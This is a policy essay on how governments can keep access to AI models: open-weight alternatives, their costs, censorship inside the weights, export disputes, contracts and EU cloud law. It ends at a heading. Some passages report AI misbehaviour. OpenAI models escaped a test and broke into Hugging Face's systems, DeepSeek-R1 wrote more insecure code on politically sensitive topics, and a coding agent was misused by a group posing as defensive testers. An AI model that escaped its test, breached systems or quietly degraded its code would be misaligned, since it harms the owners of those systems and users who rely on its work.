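*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) cites scholars who warn that governments often use the language of digital sovereignty to disguise an ambition for tighter control. It also mentions Dokdo, a group of islands that South Korea holds and Japan claims. GPT-4 described their ownership as disputed, which contradicts the South Korean government's position and helped motivate Korean efforts to build national models. South Korea is entitled to argue its case, but pupils would learn less from a model that couldn't tell them that Japan disagrees.

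The worry is greater in the United Arab Emirates, which Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, rates "not free". OpenAI has argued that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal, but if that is wrong, Emiratis can't vote their rulers out.

Hosting a model in a democracy doesn't remove the risk of surveillance either. De Bilbao pointed out that a 2023 EU regulation lets authorities in one member state order a cloud company to produce electronic evidence, wherever the data is stored. Moving a claimant's questions from Microsoft to Bleu makes them harder for American investigators to obtain, but no harder for European ones.

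The best reply to this objection is that people can challenge their own government in ways that they can't challenge a foreign one. A German court can order Delos to stop an unlawful practice, and German voters can remove the minister who approved it, but neither has any power over the US Commerce Secretary. I think this reply is strong for Germany and France, where national hosting therefore benefits citizens as well as officials, but it is very weak for the Emirates.

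Even in a democracy, courts and elections can restrain the ministry only if people find out what it is doing. Courts and elections also protect majorities better than minorities. Yew and colleagues describe how, since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights to own, control, access and possess their data, against the claims of the federal government. For these nations, a data centre in Ottawa may still be under someone else's control.

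A government that hosts a foreign model on its own soil could reduce these risks by limiting how long it keeps users' questions, requiring a judge's approval to search them, and publishing the system prompt. It should put those rules into law before the service opens, while it still needs the public's trust to attract users.

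## Open-weight models as a fallback: Apertus and the Chinese releases

A government that can't persuade an American provider to hand over its weights can download an open-weight model instead. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus models with CSCS, Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. The models are modest in size and unusually well documented. Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and Qwen, from Alibaba, are much larger and more capable, but their developers publish far less about how they made them.

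### What each release contains

The Swiss AI Initiative offers Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. It documents the training data, code and methods, and the principles it trained the models to follow. It says it respected website owners' opt-outs from AI training, removed personal data, and designed Apertus to meet the EU's AI Act. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists two people from the Swiss law firm Vischer among its advisers.

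Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as the larger Apertus model. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026 with code and a 47-page technical report. The company described how it collected the training data but did not release the data, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out.

| What a country can do | Closed model through an API | Kimi K3 | Apertus |
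|---|---|---|---|
| Run it | While the provider allows | Yes, on a very large server | Yes, on one or a few chips |
| Freeze it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test it | Mostly by reading answers | Answers and the probabilities behind them | Answers and the probabilities behind them |
| Change it | Instructions, sometimes paid extra training | Instructions and weights | Instructions, weights and training data |
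| Explain it | Rarely | Partly | Further, but not fully |
| Rebuild it | No | No | In principle, with a supercomputer |

Freezing a model protects its user from retirements and silent updates. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) warns that a developer can replace or remove the files on a public website, so the user should store a copy. It also warns that different chips and software can change the answers that identical weights produce, so a ministry should record its whole set-up and repeat its tests when it buys new machines.

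Access to the weights also allows better tests. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and anyone running the weights can read these probabilities. A health ministry could use them to estimate how confident a model is in a suggested diagnosis. It could also ask a closed model to state its confidence, but Michaelov and colleagues warn that the stated figure may not match the model's internal probabilities.

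Kimi K3 is free to download, but its licence restricts large companies that sell access to models. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, according to a clause quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that internal use is unrestricted. A ministry that runs K3 on its own servers therefore needs no agreement, but one that rents K3 from a large local cloud company depends on that company's contract with Moonshot.

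### Why the weights don't explain the answers

Suppose the Philippine foreign ministry runs Kimi on its own machines and finds that it gives evasive answers about the South China Sea, where China and the Philippines have competing claims. A researcher with access to the weights can find which internal signals appear when the model evades the question, suppress them, and see whether the model then answers directly.

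That would show how the model produces the evasion, but not what in its training caused it. The relevant documents may have been missing from the training data, human raters may have rewarded caution, or the model may have learned from another model's answers. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that weights are only sometimes enough for studying a model's inner workings, and that researchers may also need the data or the training code.

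With Apertus, the researcher could search the training data for documents about the dispute. A stronger test would be to train two small models, one without those documents, and compare their answers. Doing this at full size would take a supercomputer, and nobody can read everything in the training data. Apertus therefore makes an explanation possible, but finding it can still be slow and expensive.

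Open weights can also help people outside the government. If a ministry names its exact model version and publishes its system prompt, a newspaper or a teachers' union can put hundreds of questions to its own copy and show officials the results. Neither could do this with a closed model in a government data centre. But someone still has to pay for the computing, and Apertus is much cheaper to run than Kimi K3.

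Some organisations already use Apertus. In March 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative announced that a version with extra training was being used for in-house translation in Ticino, Switzerland's Italian-speaking canton. Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one engineer can download a model many times and never deploy it. Version 1.5 added image input and reasoning.

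### How far behind open models were in December 2026

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap with the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

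The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

Other measures give somewhat different results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index at its October launch, when the leader had 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). New closed models probably explain much of the widening, but Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests between versions.

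Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers, deliberately or not, train on material resembling the public questions. A ministry should therefore write its own test questions and keep them private.

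The gap was much wider for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports joint tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agencies tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

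These results have limits. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. K3's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark, and the simulated network had no defenders. The results also don't show how K3.1 Pro, a later model, would perform.

The assessment still helps in judging whether an open model could have replaced what foreign organisations lost in June 2026. Those using Claude Mythos 5 to look for flaws in power and water systems needed a model with strong security skills. K3 was not yet available, as its weights came out six weeks after the order. The most capable open-weight model for such work in June was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which did worse than K3 on both tests. Open models would probably have been a poor substitute, although the comparison is imperfect because a defender has to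 find and fix flaws rather than build a working attack.

A weaker model may be enough for ordinary office work. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 63.3 on a benchmark of questions about large document collections, compared with 69.9 for Fable 5, 63.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41.4 for GLM-5.2. The 6.6-point gap between K3 and Fable 5 would probably be acceptable for a benefits assistant that takes its facts from official pages. Apertus is weaker than K3, but it may be enough for translation or sorting letters.

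### What one ministry would pay

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in about four bits each, so they need at least 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes. Dell lists the model as compatible with one of its Nvidia B300 servers. Eight B300 chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the weights and the conversations in progress.

A ministry with 10,000 employees who each send 10 requests a day, 220 days a year, would send 22 million requests a year. If each request has 3,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and the model writes 1,500 tokens in response, including its reasoning, it would write about 5,200 tokens a second during an eight-hour day. The estimate below assumes that one server can handle this and that a second covers busy periods and breakdowns. The chip and staff prices are also assumptions, but the API prices are Moonshot's for K3.1 Pro,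 a model of similar size.

| Cost | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | 16 chips × 8,760 hours × $6 | $841,000 |
| Staff | 6 engineers × $150,000 | $900,000 |
| **Running its own copy** | | **$1.74 million** |
| API input | 66 billion tokens × $2 per million | $132,000 |
| API output | 33 billion tokens × $10 per million | $330,000 |
| **Renting through the API** | | **$462,000** |

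Running its own copy would cost this ministry almost four times as much as using Moonshot's API. If chips cost $3 an hour, the ratio would be about three, and at $12 it would be between five and six. Sharing the servers and engineers among several ministries would narrow the difference. The estimate excludes security approval and connecting the model to government systems, much of which the ministry would have to pay for either way.

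Analysts quoted by Outlook Business expect few users to run K3 themselves because of the computing cost. A small country could instead use Apertus 70B, whose weights take about 140 gigabytes at ordinary precision and fit on one B300 chip. Two such chips would cost about $105,000 a year at the same price, so the engineers would be the main expense.

A cheaper plan is to store K3 on a disk, test it twice a year and rent chips only in an emergency. This works well if the problem is with one provider, but less well if an export order cuts off many countries at once, because they would all try to rent the same chips. Buying chips in advance is also harder in the five countries that the American rule of November 2026 added to its licence requirements, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

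### Political restrictions inside the weights

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. The best-known measurements come from CAISI, which reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's open-weight models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. The result is credible, but CAISI is an American government body and its questions were about Chinese narratives, so the test couldn't show whether the American models repeated their own government's narratives.

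Hosting a model locally removes only some restrictions. A ministry that runs DeepSeek's weights itself avoids the filter in DeepSeek's app, which can delete an answer the model has already begun to write. But restrictions that come from training are in the weights, so local hosting doesn't remove them.

The security company CrowdStrike found such effects in November 2025, when it tested the released weights of DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's outer filters. R1's code had serious security flaws in 19 per cent of cases when the request contained no politically sensitive words. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

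CrowdStrike suggested that R1's political training might have had an unintended side effect on its code. It did not show that anyone had designed R1 to sabotage its users. The result concerns one model from January 2025 and is an average over many requests, so a single flawed program would not prove the effect. Senator Cotton's office has made the much broader claim that Chinese models write worse and more vulnerable code when the user is American. CrowdStrike's Tibet result doesn't support that claim, because it concerns the subject of the request rather than the user's nationality.

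Further training can remove at least the obvious refusals. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained on answers to about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. Perplexity reported that the new model answered sensitive questions fully and reasoned as well as the original, but it did the evaluation itself. A model that no longer refuses can also still leave out facts or favour one side.

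A government that retrains a model also chooses what replaces the old restrictions. The Philippine foreign ministry could train Kimi to discuss the South China Sea openly, or to present Manila's position as the only one. To tell which it had done, outsiders would need the retrained weights or the ministry's training examples. They should test the model in both Filipino and English, since a model's political judgments can vary with the language.

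These results come from DeepSeek models released in 2025, so a government considering Kimi K3.1 Pro or a new Qwen should repeat the tests. It can run the same requests with and without sensitive names, check the resulting code for flaws, and have historians grade open-ended answers without telling them which model wrote each one.

### The next version may not come

Nobody can switch off a model that a ministry has already downloaded, but the ministry has no right to the next version. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg. The company had already experimented with offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, according to the newsletter Interconnected. Alibaba needs to recover the cost of training its models, and free downloads earn it no direct revenue.

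Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data because it didn't want an open release to advance the most dangerous cyber skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the released model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. It still beat its predecessor, so a country that updated would not have lost capability. But a foreign security agency that wanted the stronger version had no say in Moonshot's decision.

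China's government may impose limits of its own. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting tools that use AI to find security flaws. The draft was open for public comment, and its effect on general-purpose open-weight models is unclear. If the rules covered those models, a country that had turned to Kimi to escape American export controls would be subject to Chinese ones.

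Chinese developers also depend on American decisions. *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the U.S. government and American AI companies were clamping down on methods those developers had long relied on. If the clampdown works, the gap with closed models could widen again. Apertus also depends on the United States, since the Swiss trained it on Nvidia chips.

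### The July 2026 dispute in Washington

Kimi K3's release on 16 July revived an argument inside the US government about Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had considered several measures in 2025, including adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist of organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Another measure would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who favoured light regulation had blocked these measures, but some of those officials had since left.

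By late July the options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy chief, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable (training its own model on Fable's answers) and called this theft of American technology.

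Supporters of limits also worried that software companies might build on models with hidden security weaknesses, and that criminals could download the same models. Senator Cotton's office was particularly concerned that military contractors used a coding tool based on Kimi. That concern is reasonable because developers often choose a model for its price and may not check how it behaves on military work.

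Opponents argued that open models speed up innovation and help defenders. David Sacks, by then an outside White House adviser, said that the leading closed companies wanted the government to eliminate their competition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models, and the company's alliance for open security tools grew to more than 230 members. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because everyone who runs one needs chips.

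OpenAI's position is less clear. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support a ban. OpenAI could oppose a complete ban and still want narrower limits.

The administration then changed course and focused on making American models more competitive. In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted an expert who said that limits on the use of Chinese models were still under negotiation. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not put the developers on the Entity List over distillation but was moving towards narrower restrictions, such as bans on government purchases.

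An American ban could remove K3 from American cloud platforms, where many governments would look for it first, though it would not delete the model from a server in Nairobi. Sanctions on Moonshot might also frighten local cloud companies and banks, as the sanctions on the International Criminal Court did. Interconnected points out that K3's licence makes this easier. American courts might treat a free download as exempt "information", but a paid agreement with Moonshot is plainly a business deal that sanctions could forbid. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one.

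### Misuse and the case for access

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, often cheaply. A provider that discovers a problem with a closed model can add a filter, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Once it has released the weights, it can only ask people to download a safer version, which an attacker has no reason to do.

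Even before anyone tampered with them, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a more practical danger that researchers reported in October 2026. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and the fix reveals where the flaw is. GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at roughly $1,000 each.

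Closed models can also be misused. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations, presenting the work to it as defensive testing. Anthropic noticed the attack, but if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider could have seen it, and the victims would have had to detect it themselves.

Defenders need capable models too, and not all of them can get closed ones. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to decode the material they had left behind. A closed model's safety filter might have blocked some of that work because the material looked like an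 attack.

Whether a release does more good than harm depends on what it adds to the models people can already download. K3 was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2 but was still far from the best closed models at hacking, and most documented attacks exploit familiar weaknesses such as missing updates and default passwords. The benefits to countries that might otherwise lose access probably justify releasing a model at that level. The case for release is much weaker if a model can reliably break into well-defended networks, because attackers could use it on the day it came out, while a hospital may need months to repair its systems.

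Moonshot's removal of hacking data is more promising than training a model to refuse, because an attacker can't recover missing knowledge by removing the model's refusals. But a score of 81 per cent shows that a good programmer, human or AI, can work out much of that knowledge from general coding skill. An attacker with enough data could teach the model the rest.

More time before the weights are released would help defenders. Moonshot offered K3 through its own API for 11 days before publishing the weights, and K3.1 Pro for 12. The joint British and American assessment came out four days before K3's weights did, leaving hardly any time to act on it. A pause of two or three months would let security agencies use the model to find flaws in hospitals and power grids first. But a pause that long would also leave countries that rely on open models further behind, and Moonshot would have to decide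 which foreign defenders got early access.

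## Contracts and government agreements on continued access

A government that rents a foreign model can ask the provider to promise not to withdraw it without notice, and ask the provider's home state to promise not to order a shutdown. Microsoft made the best-known promise by a company in April 2025.

### What Microsoft promised Europe

On 30 April 2025, during a trade dispute between the EU and the Trump administration, Microsoft (2025) announced commitments to its European customers. It promised to "promptly and vigorously" contest any government order to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. If a court requires it to suspend services, European partners are to keep them running. Microsoft said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use them.

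Contracts with European national governments and the European Commission include the promise to fight in court, which binds the American parent company as well as its subsidiaries. The Spanish government could presumably enforce it. A city council or a hospital with its own contract probably could not, and neither could the International Criminal Court, which is not a national government.

The promise also leaves out the most likely kind of cut-off. Borghem (2025), in *Analysis of Microsoft’s new “European digital commitments”*, points out that it covers an order to stop Microsoft's European operations, but not an order to stop serving particular customers, which is how sanctions work. He adds that Microsoft could fight an order, lose, and then have to obey it. Borghem works for Cleura, a cloud company that competes with Microsoft, but the wording of the commitment supports him on both points.

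Going to court may also take too long. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June 2026 letter. Microsoft could sue the same evening it received such an order, but its customers would lose their service unless a judge suspended the order. The Swiss copies would come into use even later, because Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would turn to them "if we ever find ourselves losing", according to Fortune.

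Borghem doubts that the partners could do much with the code. They would need the tools that turn it into working software, and would then have to maintain an enormous product they didn't write. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the weights of AI models, so a partner might restore email and storage but not an AI assistant that depended on those weights. An American export order could also cover the code. Transferring it from a Swiss repository to a French company would then be a re-export, which Microsoft can't license on its own.

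No government is known to have ordered Microsoft to stop its European cloud, so nobody has tested the commitment. Claude Fable 5 disappeared from Microsoft's platform in June 2026, but the order was addressed to Anthropic and the rest of the cloud kept running. In *One year on*, Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) reported that the clause was now in government contracts and that Microsoft had set up a continuity partnership with Delos Cloud. They did not describe any rehearsal or mention the Swiss repository.

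Microsoft has also appointed a board of European nationals to oversee its European data centres. According to Microsoft, the board has been in place since June 2025, and its members work for the Irish company that owns the data centres. That company is a Microsoft subsidiary. Borghem notes that Microsoft never claimed the board could keep customers connected.

A provider's promise to sue still has some value. Chavez (2026) argues in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that measures like these can't stop a cut-off but can slow it down, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it. A provider that has made this promise can't simply negotiate in private, as Anthropic did in June.

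### Eight clauses a public buyer could demand

A ministry buying an AI service could ask for much more than Microsoft offered. Most of the clauses below already appear in other software contracts. A change log is a dated list of every change to the model, its filters and its default settings. In a deposit, often called escrow, a neutral third party holds a copy of the model's weights and releases it to the customer if certain events occur.

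| Clause | Export order | Sanctions | Retirement | Value change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The order overrides it | Sanctions override it, unless the government allows time to wind down | Works | Works if it covers changes in behaviour |
| Fixed version | No help | No help | Works until the shutdown date | Stops new weights, but new filters only if it names them |
| Change log | No help | No help | Little help | Shows what changed and when |
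| Testing before an update | No help | No help | Shows whether the replacement is good enough | Works if the buyer may refuse the update |
| Audit rights | No help | No help | Little help | Can uncover unannounced changes |
| Deposit of weights | Works only if the buyer received them before the order | Same, and the third party may refuse to deal with the buyer | Works if the buyer has the hardware | Lets the buyer go back to the old version |
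| Exit help | May cover data, but not the model | Usually needs a government licence | Works | Works |
| Compensation | Only if the provider accepted this risk | Payment may also need a licence | Works if the provider breaks its promise | Only if the contract defines the promised behaviour |

Contracts control a provider's decisions much better than its government's, and even then the wording has to fit AI. Contracts Finder, the British government's register of public contracts, lists a 2024 contract with Microsoft for analysis of state-backed cyber threats. Microsoft must give at least 90 working days' notice before ending it over unpaid bills, while the government can leave with no more than 30 days' notice. These terms are good for the buyer, but if an AI contract used the same wording, the provider could replace the model while keeping the contract in force. The notice period therefore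 has to apply to each model version. A year would be a sensible opening demand, although the evidence that longer notice prevents late migrations is weak.

A testing clause could use the kind of written requirements that Chishti and colleagues recommend. In their example, at least 95 per cent of a coding assistant's database code must pass the tests, all its structured output must be in the right format, and none of its code may break the security rules. An education ministry could attach a similar list to its contract, with questions about history and a minimum score for each topic.

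Chishti and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out where to set such thresholds or how many times to repeat each test. A provider would be right to reject a clause that made one bad answer a breach of contract, but it might accept one that let the ministry stay on the old version for six months after a failed test. The clause should also let the provider fix a dangerous flaw immediately, as long as it explains the change within a few days.

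Depositing model weights is the term that providers are likely to resist most, because they could lose their main asset if the weights leaked. A small country could instead ask for an option to rent dedicated capacity for a retired model at a price fixed in advance.

### Why a government order defeats most of the clauses

Commercial contracts usually excuse a party that can't perform because of events beyond its control (force majeure). One Microsoft partner agreement lists embargoes, acts of civil or military authority, and changes in the law among these events. Some cloud contracts go further and let the supplier end the service if a new regulation makes it difficult to run.

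Suppose a contract promises a ministry a year's notice before it loses access to a model, but excuses the provider if the provider's government orders a shutdown. If that order comes, the provider can switch off the model immediately without breaking the contract. The ministry can't insist on the notice period, and the provider owes it no compensation.

Deleting the clause would not restore access to the model, because an American court will not order a company to commit an export offence, and a company will break a contract rather than face criminal penalties. But the ministry might at least get compensation. English courts, for example, generally accept foreign law as an excuse for not performing a contract only if that law applies in the place where the party has to perform. A British ministry would therefore have a better claim if English law governed the contract, the provider had to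 run the model in Britain, and the provider had expressly accepted the risk of an American order.

Sanctions would block even that, because an American company generally can't pay a customer on the sanctions list without a licence.

Providers can fairly object to accepting liability for government orders that cut off access. They don't control their government, and a single order could bring claims from every foreign customer on the same day, a kind of loss that insurers dislike. A provider would probably refuse or raise its price, so a ministry may do better to ask for a refund of prepaid fees and a fixed sum towards the cost of moving to another system.

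Many public bodies are far from being able to negotiate terms like these. Borghem writes that Microsoft's standard agreement is governed by Washington State law and requires customers to sue there. He also cites research on 140 Swedish public bodies, none of which had access to all the terms that applied to their use of a popular Microsoft service.

A provider can still make some useful promises without having to break the law to keep them. It can promise to send the customer a copy of any order unless the law forbids it, to apply for a licence on the customer's behalf, and to preserve any version of the model that the customer paid to adapt. Because the customer will depend mainly on what it already has if an order comes, the contract can also require preparation, such as regular exports of the customer's data and a yearly trial of a substitute model.

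### What published agreements contain

Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and published both. They describe areas of cooperation, have no legal force, and do not guarantee access for any period. The published texts of El Salvador's agreement with xAI don't mention a notice period for changes. Governments may have better terms in private contracts, but outsiders can't check.

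The EU's model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI cover documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and audits, and require the supplier to help explain the system's output to the people it affects. They leave liability and governing law to the rest of the contract, and do not cover what happens if a foreign government orders restrictions on exports. They also suit a system built for one buyer better than a general model rented by thousands of customers, since no single ministry can expect to get the training records of Claude or GPT.

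### The EU's technology sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the letter to Anthropic, the European Commission proposed changing what public bodies may buy. The package contains bills on chips and on cloud and AI, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology in energy, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

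The most relevant part is the Cloud and AI Development Act. It would sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels, outlined in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026):

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can demonstrate independence from countries outside the EU.
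3. The provider is under European ownership and control and meets rules on staff. The Commission may make an exception for providers from "associated" countries, on conditions that include having no power to make them degrade or disrupt a service.
4. The provider has effective control over all the software, nobody outside the EU controls its development or maintenance, and the service holds a high-level European security certificate. There is no exception for associated countries.

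Each member state would assess which level each part of its public sector needs, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), published by the think tank Open Future, puts about 70 per cent of public activities at level 1, the lowest. Großwald puts roughly 1 per cent, including defence, in the most critical tier. An assistant that answers questions about benefits would probably be at level 1, where an American company could run it from Frankfurt and could switch it off if the US government ordered it to.

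Level 2 may not keep American companies out either. Irion thinks it leaves room for the "sovereign cloud" arrangements they already sell with local partners.

Level 3 would be harder for them. After June 2026 the United States could hardly argue that it has no power to make a provider disrupt a service. But a European company running a closed American model might meet the ownership rules and still lose the model if the American provider stopped supplying it. Chavez makes this point about the whole proposal, noting that a European-owned service may depend on American chips, software or updates. Level 4 would presumably exclude closed American models if their weights count as software. Irion notes that the assessment leaves out hardware.

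According to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the Act would also make it easier to build data centres through "acceleration zones" and support for strategic projects.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as in progress on 18 November. That month, members of Parliament said they wanted it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

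Some companies and groups, mostly from outside the EU, consider the Act discriminatory, and the United States may retaliate. Before the package appeared, Steptoe warned that it could escalate a trade dispute. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already hinted that the United States would lower steel tariffs only if Europe loosened its digital rules. Irion instead objects that the Act will probably preserve the status quo. She and Warso want public bodies to use several suppliers by default.

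A rule requiring several suppliers would have been more useful in June 2026 than a rule on ownership, because a ministry that had already tested a second model could have switched to it the next morning. At least one supplier would need to be outside the United States, since a broad American order could otherwise cut off access to all of them.

### Trusted partners and Pax Silica

At the G7 summit in June 2026, European leaders wanted access to the best American models while Europe was still developing alternatives. Macron led talks on supplying the models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The National cited a Reuters report that these partners could be countries or companies.

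It matters a great deal whether the partners are countries or companies. If France were the partner, its government could decide whether a hospital or a bank needed the model more. If the partners were companies, Washington could approve the bank and leave the hospital out. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the idea as conditional access, in which the United States decides who gets a model, on what terms and for which uses. It would also rank America's allies.

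The leaders did not agree on a scheme at the summit, and the G7 does not seem to have announced one since. Nine days after the summit, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" for a list of American organisations.

The EU had another chance that month, when the State Department was recruiting members for Pax Silica, an alliance to build supply chains for chips, minerals and AI that don't depend on China. Germany and the EU both joined in June, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). Reiners reports that France delayed the EU's entry until it received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Those controls could have affected ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the world's leading chip makers depend on.

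Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the agreement. The EU had protected its right to sell ASML's machines, but Viola did not get his main request, a guarantee of access to American chips and models.

The EU probably missed an opportunity here, because Washington wanted its signature and now has it. But the EU still has something to offer. Chavez suggests that binding American limits on cut-offs could give the Commission grounds to admit American providers to the higher levels of its cloud law. In the version of his essay published by CNAS (2026), he adds that an assurance would have to come soon, while the EU's rules are unfinished and its largest investments are still only planned.

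### Should Washington guarantee access?

Reiners wants the United States to guarantee its allies access to American AI. He thinks fear of a cut-off is pushing Europe towards Chinese open-weight models, the opposite of what Washington wants. The administration accepted a similar argument in 2025, when it relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China on the grounds that a shortage would only help Nvidia's Chinese rival, Huawei. CEPA's *Tech 2030* had also called on the United States to restore trust that it would not cut Europe off.

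In a post called *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the State Department, dismissed Europe's plans for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive, according to Reiners. Reiners complains that Helberg never addressed Europe's reasons for wanting sovereignty.

Chavez gives a fuller version of the economic argument, although he also wants Washington to limit its own powers. He warns that Europe could spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return, and fall behind while AI is advancing quickly. This is a serious objection to replacing every American service, but a much weaker one to seeking a guarantee of continued access, because a country that accepts his argument will keep depending on American models and need the guarantee even more.

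A better argument against an unconditional guarantee is that the United States can't predict what a future model will be able to do, and may need to act within hours if one turns out to help attackers. Chavez therefore proposes rules for cut-offs instead of a ban on them. The United States could cut off an ally only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, stealing weights or a serious security breach. Normally it would have to name the legal power it was using and give the ally notice and time to fix the problem. Hospitals and other essential public services would keep their AI systems even during a full cut-off.

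If the government's concern was a whole model, as it was in June 2026, Chavez's rules would require it to justify the breadth of its order and choose the narrowest order that worked. An order against every foreigner would probably have failed that test. But Chavez also allows a faster procedure for emergencies, and officials in June believed they had one. Someone outside the Commerce Department would still have to check that belief, even if the check came a few days later.

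Tech Policy Press' *Washington Could Activate a Kill Switch to Terminate European Access* describes a deliberate cut-off of Europe as a remote possibility, partly because transatlantic trade and investment are so valuable to both sides. If so, Washington would give up very little by guaranteeing access with an exception for real emergencies. Its refusal to give even an informal guarantee suggests that it wants to remain able to cut Europe off.

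### What made the GPS promise believable

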